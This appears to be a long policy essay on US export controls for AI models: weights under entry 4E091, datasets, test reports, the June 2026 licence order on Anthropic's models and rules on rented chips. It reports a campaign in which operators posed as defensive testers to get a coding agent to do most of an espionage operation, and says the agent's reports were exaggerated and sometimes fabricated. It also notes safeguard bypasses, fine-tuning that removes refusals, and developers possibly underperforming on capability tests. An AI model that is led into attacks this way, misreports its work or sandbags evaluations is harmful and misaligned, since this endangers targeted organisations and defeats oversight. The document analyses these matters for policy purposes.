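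Small specialist portions of a training dataset need to be classified separately. The company may have paid chip engineers to write two thousand worked answers about manufacturing advanced semiconductors. If some of those answers contain unpublished know-how required for a listed process, they need the same licence as they would in a manual, even if the rest of the dataset runs to trillions of words.

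**The test report's** classification likewise depends on its contents. Scores on public benchmarks describe the model and do not help anyone produce a listed item. Prompts that defeat the model's refusals may be dangerous, but it is hard to see which listed product they would be "required" for. Transcripts are riskier, and Just Security explains that the definitions in both regimes depend on what information can do, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a tester asks for help with a controlled guidance system and the model answers correctly and in detail, the saved answer may itself be controlled. A nonsensical answer would not be, because it is not necessary for anything. Someone who understands guidance systems has to read the transcript to tell which kind of answer it contains, and the testers may not have such a person.

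| File | Infrared seeker (ITAR) | General language model (EAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Controlled, unless a documented civil purpose supports a release | Probably EAR99, if 4E091 does not apply |
| Dataset | Labelled military targets almost certainly controlled; ordinary footage probably not; labelled civilian vehicles arguable | Mostly unlisted or outside the EAR; specialist portions may be controlled |
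| Test report | Detailed failures probably controlled; a headline figure probably not | Scores unlisted; transcripts depend on their content |

The last question on the list, about end use, matters little for the seeker, which already needs a licence. End use could be the only reason the language model needs one, for example if the partner abroad turned out to be designing missiles.

### What a research group may share

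Most AI researchers rely on the exclusions for published material and fundamental research, and rarely classify anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to the BIS *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

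The allowance for manuscripts and datasets submitted to a journal also covers files sent privately to co-authors, conference organisers and others doing fundamental research, at home or abroad, if the group intends to release the material once a journal or conference accepts it. It does not cover files sent to a commercial partner bound by a confidentiality agreement.

Research can keep the exclusion despite some kinds of review before publication. BIS allows a short delay to protect patent rights, and it allows a sponsor to check the draft only for proprietary information that the sponsor supplied. Researchers who voluntarily submit their work to the US government for review also keep the exclusion if they respect the outcome. Research loses the exclusion if a sponsor can veto publication, because the researchers are no longer free to publish. If a restriction later expires, the results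 can qualify again.

AI groups often restrict part of their work without thinking of it as a restriction. A team may publish a paper and a model but withhold the test questions so that future models can't train on the answers, or describe a weakness in general terms but withhold the working prompts. Under BIS's rule, results that are technology or software become subject to the EAR once somebody decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. The published paper stays outside the EAR, but the withheld part has to go through the classification steps. Most such files would be classified as EAR99, so losing the exclusion doesn't necessarily mean that they need a licence, though a private set of questions and answers about making a listed toxin might.

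The ITAR exclusion for fundamental research is narrower than the EAR one in several ways. Fundamental research is one of the ITAR's listed channels into the "public domain", along with bookshops and public libraries. Just Security describes it as research at universities, so a company's laboratory, which can use the EAR exclusion, would struggle to use the ITAR one. Under the conditions Oklahoma State University quotes, university research loses its status if the university or its researchers accept "other restrictions" on publishing the results, or if the US government pays for the work and imposes specific controls on access and dissemination. The quoted passage has no list, like the one in the EAR, of reviews that don't affect this status, so a sponsor's right to read the draft, which is safe under the EAR, calls for more care under the ITAR.

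Neither exclusion covers the inputs to research. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from a US national laboratory at Stanford, warns that controlled technology or software stays controlled when researchers use it for fundamental research. If the seeker contractor gives a university its labelled tank images, the professor may be free to publish a new training method, but the images remain under the ITAR. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* says the same of information received for a project, and adds that physical shipments and controlled equipment are not exempt.

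### Foreign staff and students

The same distinction between inputs and results applies when a research group shares material with its foreign members. Results that qualify as fundamental research are not subject to the EAR, so discussing them with a Chinese or Iranian doctoral student is not a deemed export, but giving that student access to controlled input data may be.

Whether controlled weights count as software or technology is unsettled. Giving a foreign employee a copy inside the company's California office is a deemed export if the weights are technology, but not if they are more like object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. BIS lists weights under technology, which favours the stricter reading. Just Security notes that civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a company that guesses wrong can't plead good faith.

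LBNL (Berkeley Lab) tells its staff that the fundamental-research exclusion applies only if they have accepted no citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. A university that agrees to keep foreigners off a project to avoid one licensing problem may therefore lose the exclusion for all the results and have to classify everything it produces.

Controls also apply to a file after it has been lawfully exported. Suppose a laboratory in France receives controlled technology and employs a Brazilian. Under the EAR, it may share the technology with him without new permission if the United States would have allowed the export to Brazil without a licence. If a licence would have been required, the laboratory may still be able to share it with him if he is a permanent employee. One of the rules that allow this requires the laboratory to screen him for "substantive contacts" with countries under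 a US arms embargo, such as regular travel or business ties. The ITAR's default rule is stricter. The text reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database, requires the State Department's written approval before the recipient discloses technical data to a national of another country.

Universities and defence companies usually handle this with a technology control plan, a written set of rules about who may open which files. Just Security recommends the same for AI laboratories, including staff screening, access controls, training, audits and logs of how employees use internal models. This is routine for the seeker project, because everyone knows which folder is sensitive. It is harder at a company with a general model, where the controlled material may be a few hundred answers in a training set or one transcript in a test report, and possibly nobody has looked for it.

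## Should model weights be controlled?

Model weights are the easiest AI artefact to name on a control list. A company with a general-purpose model knows where its weights are. They fill a few very large files, which the company already guards because they cost so much to produce. The United States added weights to its control list in January 2025, in entry 4E091, but no company ever had to comply with the entry, and the government moved to abolish it in November 2026.

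### The case for controlling the file

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the entry and gives the government's reasons for it. Developers often publish a model's design and supporting code, and a competitor may be able to reverse-engineer any design details or code they withhold. BIS argued that this can be much easier than training new weights, so someone who obtains the weights gets the part that is hardest to replace.

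BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It thought the risk of diversion was even greater with weights, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It saw some risk even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country, so it wanted to require licences worldwide and not just for hostile states.

Another argument for controlling weights is that anyone who has them can avoid or remove the model's safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. The filters are separate programs on the company's servers, so anyone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out. The company may also have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing.

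To justify controlling model weights, BIS cited assessments by US intelligence and homeland-security officials that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks. It wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread, but did not claim that a control would permanently prevent that spread.

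Controlling weights also places relatively little burden on ordinary foreign customers, because most of them want a model's answers and don't need the weights. BIS left access through applications and APIs unrestricted for this reason. The controls do burden customers who need their own copy, such as a hospital that may not send patient records abroad or a company that wants to alter the model in ways the developer doesn't offer.

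### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train. BIS defined parameters as any values learned during training, so the term included all the weights. A developer had to count the operations in the original training run and any later training, but not those used to collect and curate the data. BIS illustrated the count with the same arithmetic that Kaplan and colleagues used, and by that arithmetic the trillion-parameter model described earlier would be just over the threshold. According to Mondaq (2025), a website that carries law firms' briefings, the entry did not necessarily cover the model's architecture or supporting code.

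A developer could try to stay below the threshold by training a small model on data generated by a large one. BIS anticipated this. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer also had to count the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to include the operations used to train it.

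A small model might take 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a third of them on unpublished answers from a private teacher model that took 2 × 10²⁶. The small model's own training is well below the threshold, but the entry would cover it because its total under the rule would be at least 2.3 × 10²⁶. If the teacher's weights were open, the developer would add only the computing used to generate the answers. If the answers were already published, the developer would add nothing. The rule therefore partly accounted for the computing used to train a teacher model, which Mertens and colleagues' formula leaves out. It would have been hard to apply to a developer that copied a rival's model through its API, though, because that developer would not know how much computing the rival had used.

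Two exclusions narrowed the entry. The first was the usual one for published material, which exempted open-weight models of any size. Mondaq points out that whether a release counts as published could depend on its licence, since some developers let anyone download a model but restrict how it can be used.

The second exclusion let the threshold change with the best published model. BIS did not want to control private models that were no better than the best model anyone could download. It therefore exempted any private model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The exemption applied even to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

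If matching the best published model would take 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a private model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, but one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would not. If a stronger open-weight model then raised the figure to 4 × 10²⁶, both would be exempt. BIS added that the figure should not fall as algorithms improve, because developers needed some certainty.

A company could not easily work out this figure alone. BIS planned to let companies classify their own models using its guidance, or technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Otherwise, companies could ask BIS to classify their models.

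### Fine-tuning a published model

Many companies start from an open-weight model, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) and keep the result private. The new weights are unpublished, so without a special provision the entry could have covered them even if the company had done very little of the training. BIS exempted such a model unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

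If a published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a quarter of that is 7.5 × 10²⁵. This is higher than the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵, so it is the limit that applies. A company that adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations is within the limit, and so is one that adds 4 × 10²⁵, even though that exceeds the fixed figure. A company that did both would also be within the limit, because it would have added 6 × 10²⁵ in total.

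| Published model | Additional training | Limit | Within the exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ (both rounds) | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | No |

The fixed figure matters only for published models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, where a quarter of the training is less than 2.5 × 10²⁵. In the last row, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the entry would cover the new model unless the moving threshold had already exempted it.

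These results assume that the 25 per cent refers to the model the company started from. The wording is unclear because BIS wrote of the operations "defined in Note 2", and the entry has two notes with that number, one on how to count operations and one on the moving threshold. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reads the percentage as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. If that model was unusually efficient and took only 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be 3 × 10²⁵. The round of 2 × 10²⁵ would still be exempt, but the round of 4 × 10²⁵ would not.

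Even on the stricter reading, the exclusion was broad. A company could take the best open-weight model, train it further with tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing and keep the resulting weights secret, and 4E091 would not cover them. End-use controls would still apply because the weights would be unpublished.

### Who could receive controlled weights

BIS required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but in practice the outcome depended on where the recipient had its headquarters. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulations in a database of AI laws, lists the United States and 18 favoured partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and much of western Europe. Companies based in these places could use a licence exception, and could keep weights in most other countries if the building and its computers met strict security standards. For companies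 based anywhere else, BIS would refuse a licence by default.

A French bank could therefore have kept a controlled model in a secure data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian bank's application to do the same would probably have been refused. A Polish bank would probably have been refused too, because Poland, although a US ally, was not on the list.

BIS was more lenient with foreign employees. It waived the deemed-export requirement for permanent, regular staff of companies from the favoured countries, so a US laboratory would not have needed a licence for each foreign engineer who could access the weights. The exemption did not mention visiting researchers or short-term contractors.

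The entry also covered some weights produced abroad by foreign companies. Under a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology or equipment, BIS claimed authority over weights produced with advanced chips and computers subject to the EAR. A company that trained a large enough model in Paris on such chips would have needed US permission to send it to a customer in Brazil. The rule still applied to weights after further training or quantisation, which shrinks the file by storing each number less precisely.

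Export licensing cannot stop theft, so BIS made security a condition of storing the weights abroad. The facility had to keep them on devices that held no other organisation's data, and to limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the facility could offer only a narrow, closely reviewed API through it. A thief could extract a one-terabyte model in six months at about 60 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections. It therefore made sense to limit the flow of data as well as control access.

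### How the entry ended

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration, which had taken office a week after the rule came out, announced that it would rescind and replace it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, although some newspapers treated it as already gone, so the August 2026 text of the regulations still referred to 4E091.

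The formal rescission came in an interim final rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it was expected to be published and take effect three days later. (A briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), dates the release to 15 November.) Most of the rule concerns foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Once the rescission takes effect, the maker of a general language model no longer has to check its weights against 4E091, and the weights are probably EAR99.

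The reasons the government gave in May 2025 for rescinding the Diffusion Rule were about the rule as a whole, and none was an argument against controlling model weights in particular. Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes the Commerce Department as objecting to "burdensome new regulatory requirements" that would have stifled innovation. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, adds the diplomatic complaint that the rule had reduced trading partners to "second-tier" status. The only later statement on the point is in the November rule, which describes the Diffusion Rule as one that "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That statement also gives no argument against controlling weights specifically.

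The complaint about burdens is weak when applied to weights. Mondaq reports that BIS did not believe any existing model met the conditions of 4E091 when it wrote the entry, so few companies had anything to license. The quotas on chips affected far more trade. The diplomatic complaint is stronger, because a Polish or Indian company had as much reason to resent a presumption of refusal for weights as for chips. The simplest explanation, though this is only a guess, is that 4E091 disappeared because it was part of a rule the new administration disliked for other reasons. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that AI companies had disagreed about the rule, and interprets its withdrawal as a change of strategy, not a broad retreat from AI export controls. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic is consistent with that interpretation.

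### Is computing power a good measure?

The usual objection to an entry like 4E091 is that the number of operations used to train a model is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. 4E091 would not have covered the kind of small biological model that worries Pilz and colleagues.

The measure is uneven among general models too, since Mertens and colleagues found that they differ in efficiency. Sparse models make the comparison even harder. If only its active parameters are counted, Kimi K3 would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about 160 trillion training tokens, more than nine times as many as the dense trillion-parameter model would need. K3 may therefore have stayed below the threshold despite its high benchmark scores, depending on how much data Moonshot used.

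Supporters of a computing threshold can reply that a developer knows how much computing a training run will use before it ends. The developer doesn't have to test the model first, or argue with BIS about which test to use. Mertens and colleagues' results also suggest that the measure works better at the frontier, where BIS wanted to use it. A government could write a separate entry for small biological models.

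This reply works at a single moment but weakens over time. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett reports, training a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later, and at the fastest rate less than 2 × 10²⁴. Both figures are well below the threshold. The 10²⁶ figure was fixed, and BIS had ruled out lowering the moving threshold as algorithms improved, so the entry would have failed to cover more and more models of the kind it was written for.

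A control-list entry could instead cover models that show a particular ability in tests, such as writing working attacks on a web browser. That would be closer to the danger, but the developer would have to finish the model before finding out whether it needed a licence. The developer might also have a reason to make the model do badly on the test. A computing threshold seems more useful for deciding which models to test than which to license.

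### The encryption precedent

Critics of controls on weights often point to encryption. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but did not charge him. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which they could export more easily than a disk, and people in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, and the government greatly relaxed the rules in 2000.

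The comparison fits weights that have already leaked, because prosecuting the person who first posted them would not recover the copies.

Before a leak, a control on the weights of a frontier model differs from the controls on encryption because it keeps back something that most foreign developers can't make themselves. The mathematics behind PGP was public, so a good programmer in another country could write an equivalent program without seeing Zimmermann's. Nobody can reproduce a frontier model's weights that way. A foreign developer has to pay for its own training run, steal the file, or wait for someone to publish a similar one.

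Key length was also a better threshold for encryption controls than training operations are for controls on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security still lists common forms of encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The number of operations used to train a model is not so exactly related to the danger it poses.

The encryption precedent also offers support for stricter controls. Publication alone does not exempt encryption software from the regulations, which control it for its "functional capacity" rather than any information it contains. That reasoning fits weights at least as well, since people run them rather than read them. Around 2000, federal appeals judges in two cases accepted that encryption source code is a form of speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It would be harder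 to make that case for a trillion numerical weights. Yet BIS classed weights as technology, a category for information, and kept the ordinary exclusion for published material.

### What the published exclusion leaves out

This choice meant that a US company could have posted its weights online for everyone, including the Chinese army, without a licence, even though it would probably have been refused one to send them to a single Polish bank. BIS also added a sentence to its security conditions for data centres clarifying that they did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights, data or code.

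BIS relied partly on a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency of the Commerce Department. The NTIA had concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights. It did not rule out restrictions on later models, and advised the government to monitor the risks so that it could act if they grew.

The exclusion is easier to defend if one expects few companies to give away a model that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. Commercial interest would then keep the most capable weights private, and the licence requirement would only have to deal with theft and careless sales. This argument assumes that every leading developer shares that interest. A company that is behind may publish its weights to win users from the leaders, and a government may encourage it to.

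Foreign publishers could also change what the US rule covered, which BIS may not have wanted. Because the threshold moved with the best published model anywhere, a release in Beijing could have removed private models in California from control under 4E091. This is reasonable if the published model is as dangerous as the private ones. But BIS compared models on widely used benchmarks, and a published model can do well on those and still be far behind at a particular dangerous task.

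### How close is Kimi K3?

Some evidence on this comes from two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which used two main tests to examine K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before it released the weights.

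Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 recent vulnerabilities into a working attack. The vulnerabilities are in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The early stages include making the program crash. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave K3 ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

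The evaluators compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills, and the leading US models, which they did not name. The US average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
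| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full attacks completed | 1 of 10 | Not reported | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

On these figures, foreign open-weight models had not made the leading US weights redundant. Anyone who stole the US weights would have gained an ability to break into browsers, which K3 did not show at all. Popular benchmarks had suggested a much smaller gap, which is a serious problem for a threshold based on those benchmarks.

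The testers call the results preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their usual tests, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gives it access and directs it to attack.

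They also switched off the external safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. This comparison is right for someone who has stolen the weights, who would switch the safeguards off too, but not for an ordinary customer, because the public versions of the US models have those safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so a criminal with an account at each company might get more help from K3, even though it is the weaker model.

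A low success rate may not matter much to such a person either. If K3 really succeeds in one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

Moonshot later released K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. People could download the weights whatever the licence said, though its terms could have determined whether K3 counted as "published" under 4E091. If Moonshot trained K3 on chips subject to US rules and used enough computing power, BIS might in theory have claimed authority over the weights, but it would have had no practical way to get them back.

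AISI had earlier tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short tasks and simulated networks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes AISI's warning that defenders "have a short window to prepare" before today's leading cyber abilities become available without the same safeguards.

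If that estimate is right, a control on one model's weights would restrict access to its cyber abilities for about half a year, after which a recipient could download a model with similar abilities. Half a year is enough time to fix a good deal of software, and each new generation of private models would start another such period. But a control on weights cannot set the length of the period, which depends on how quickly open-weight developers catch up. Those developers can learn from a leading model's outputs without having its weights.

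## Should controls reach access to a running model and its outputs?

A user abroad can get most of the benefit of a model without having its weights or the chips to run them. A foreign intelligence service can do the same, as long as the developer does not notice what the service is doing.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group appears to have run this way in 2025, using Anthropic's coding agent, a hosted model that carries out long tasks on a computer. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. It then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, including finding weaknesses, harvesting passwords and sorting the stolen data. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the operators had to check the results by hand because the model's reports were exaggerated and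 sometimes fabricated. A control on weights would not have stopped the group, because it did not need them.

Renting a model is also cheap. In June 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its most capable models. The British and American testers allowed 100 million tokens for each attack on their simulated network, which would cost between $1,000 and $5,000 at those prices. Someone who had stolen the weights would have to spend far more on hardware before their first attempt.

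However, access to a hosted model is the only item on an exporter's list that a government can recall, because the developer can switch the model off. The US government tried to recall access in June 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in important software.

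On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it failed to comply, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had sent such letters about chips fairly regularly, according to Just Security, but Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

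Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, though its older models stayed available.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported that they could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later reported that many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute. Anthropic also reports that government testers at CAISI judged its safeguards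 extraordinarily strong, both before and after it improved them, which would be hard to reconcile with Sacks's account.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because the government could name every organisation that would receive Mythos 5 but could not do that for a mass-market product.

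A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards for these and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July.

Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners before the government intervened, and its own limits continued after the licence requirement ended. Two accounts that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored access to both models, while Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published the next day, describes access for international partners as still under discussion.

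| Date in 2026 | Licence for Fable 5 | Licence for Mythos 5 | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No special requirement | No special requirement | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Required for all foreign persons | Required for all foreign persons | None |
| 26 June | Still required | Not required for named organisations and certain foreign employees | Mythos 5: approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
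| 30 June | Requirement withdrawn | Requirement withdrawn | Mythos 5: a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | None | None | Fable 5: the public worldwide. Mythos 5: the same US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The limits on Mythos 5 after 30 June were not purely a commercial choice, though. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which partners to add, and Lutnick's second letter had reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Anthropic therefore had good reason to ask the government before adding a customer.

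OpenAI similarly limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, though no licence requirement was reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

### Is access an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the statute behind the EAR), lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, the EAR's rule on military intelligence, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

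The second provision fits the order poorly because it concerns countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order also covered Canadians and Britons. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis.

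Four members of the House of Representatives raised a problem with the first provision in a letter of 18 June released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the statute's process for identifying an emerging technology, which includes consultation between agencies and public notice. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had tested all the models against one standard.

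Both provisions also depend on the export of an item, but a Fable 5 customer receives only an answer, not the weights, architecture or code. BIS previously considered this kind of arrangement a service. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside the rules if the customer received no controlled technology or source code. WilmerHale quotes the reasoning from earlier BIS guidance that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

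On BIS's earlier view, a hosted model is like a controlled machine tool, and its answers are like the parts the tool makes. Suppose a factory in Ohio uses such a tool to make parts from a foreign customer's drawings, then ships them to the customer. The factory has exported the parts, some of which may need a licence, but not the tool, even though the customer has benefited from it.

The government could reply that giving someone access to a model "releases" its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't one either. The essay predicts that the government will rely on distillation, since a user who collects enough answers can train a model that imitates the original. It counters that a skilled engineer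 can also work back from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

That comparison helps Anthropic less than it appears to. Object code is exempt only from that rule, so a company that sends controlled object code abroad has still exported it. The point about potential access is also weaker against a user who has actually distilled a model, because something valuable has then left the country. But distillation would be a poor reason to cut off a customer who uses the model for ordinary tasks, such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

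Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for published software. This seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not copy the model or pass it on.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items under the EAR. BIS had argued for the bill, which had not become law by November. Critics of the June order infer from BIS's support for the bill that it lacked this power. That support is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, because agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

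The Treasury might be able to use sanctions to restrict access to a running model. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so it does not need to show that an item has crossed a border. But the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

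Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded the department's powers. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether access is an export. That leaves other companies unsure how far the reasoning extends. Mayer Brown describes a narrow reading, in which BIS was concerned only with the models' offensive outputs, and a broad one, in which any company offering AI through the cloud might need licences for foreign customers and engineers.

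### Renting chips

BIS addressed remote access again in November 2026, this time to computing power, in the same rule that removed 4E091 from the control list. Chinese companies cannot freely import the most advanced US chips, but they could rent time on the same chips in a data centre in another country and use it to train their own models. This kind of access can therefore produce new weights as well as answers.

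As WilmerHale describes the rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power, added up across all the chips involved. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a rating of a little under 16,000 units, so about 750 reach the limit. Data centres that share work as one system count together. If a foreign data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a violation.

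The obligation continues after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys chips to serve local banks and later rents most of them to a Chinese AI company. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, which can need a licence. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt as long as the exporter reports the arrangement.

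The legal theory is different from the one behind the June order. An exported chip is plainly an item, and BIS has long set conditions on what buyers may do with exported items. A model served from a computer in California involves no exported chip, so this theory would not have supported the order to Anthropic. It also leaves an odd gap. The owner of a chip in Malaysia may need a licence to rent it to a Chinese company, but the rule seems not to cover an identical chip that has never left Virginia.

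WilmerHale still doubts that BIS has authority for the whole rule, since part of it amounts to regulating a service provided by foreign companies. The rule may also affect access to models indirectly, because exporters, according to WilmerHale, have to consider whether one of the data centre's permitted customers is training models for a company in one of the restricted countries, or providing models to it. A Singaporean firm that runs a chatbot for Chinese businesses on rented chips could therefore raise the same question as a Chinese firm that rents the chips itself.

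### Would a lawful control be worth having?

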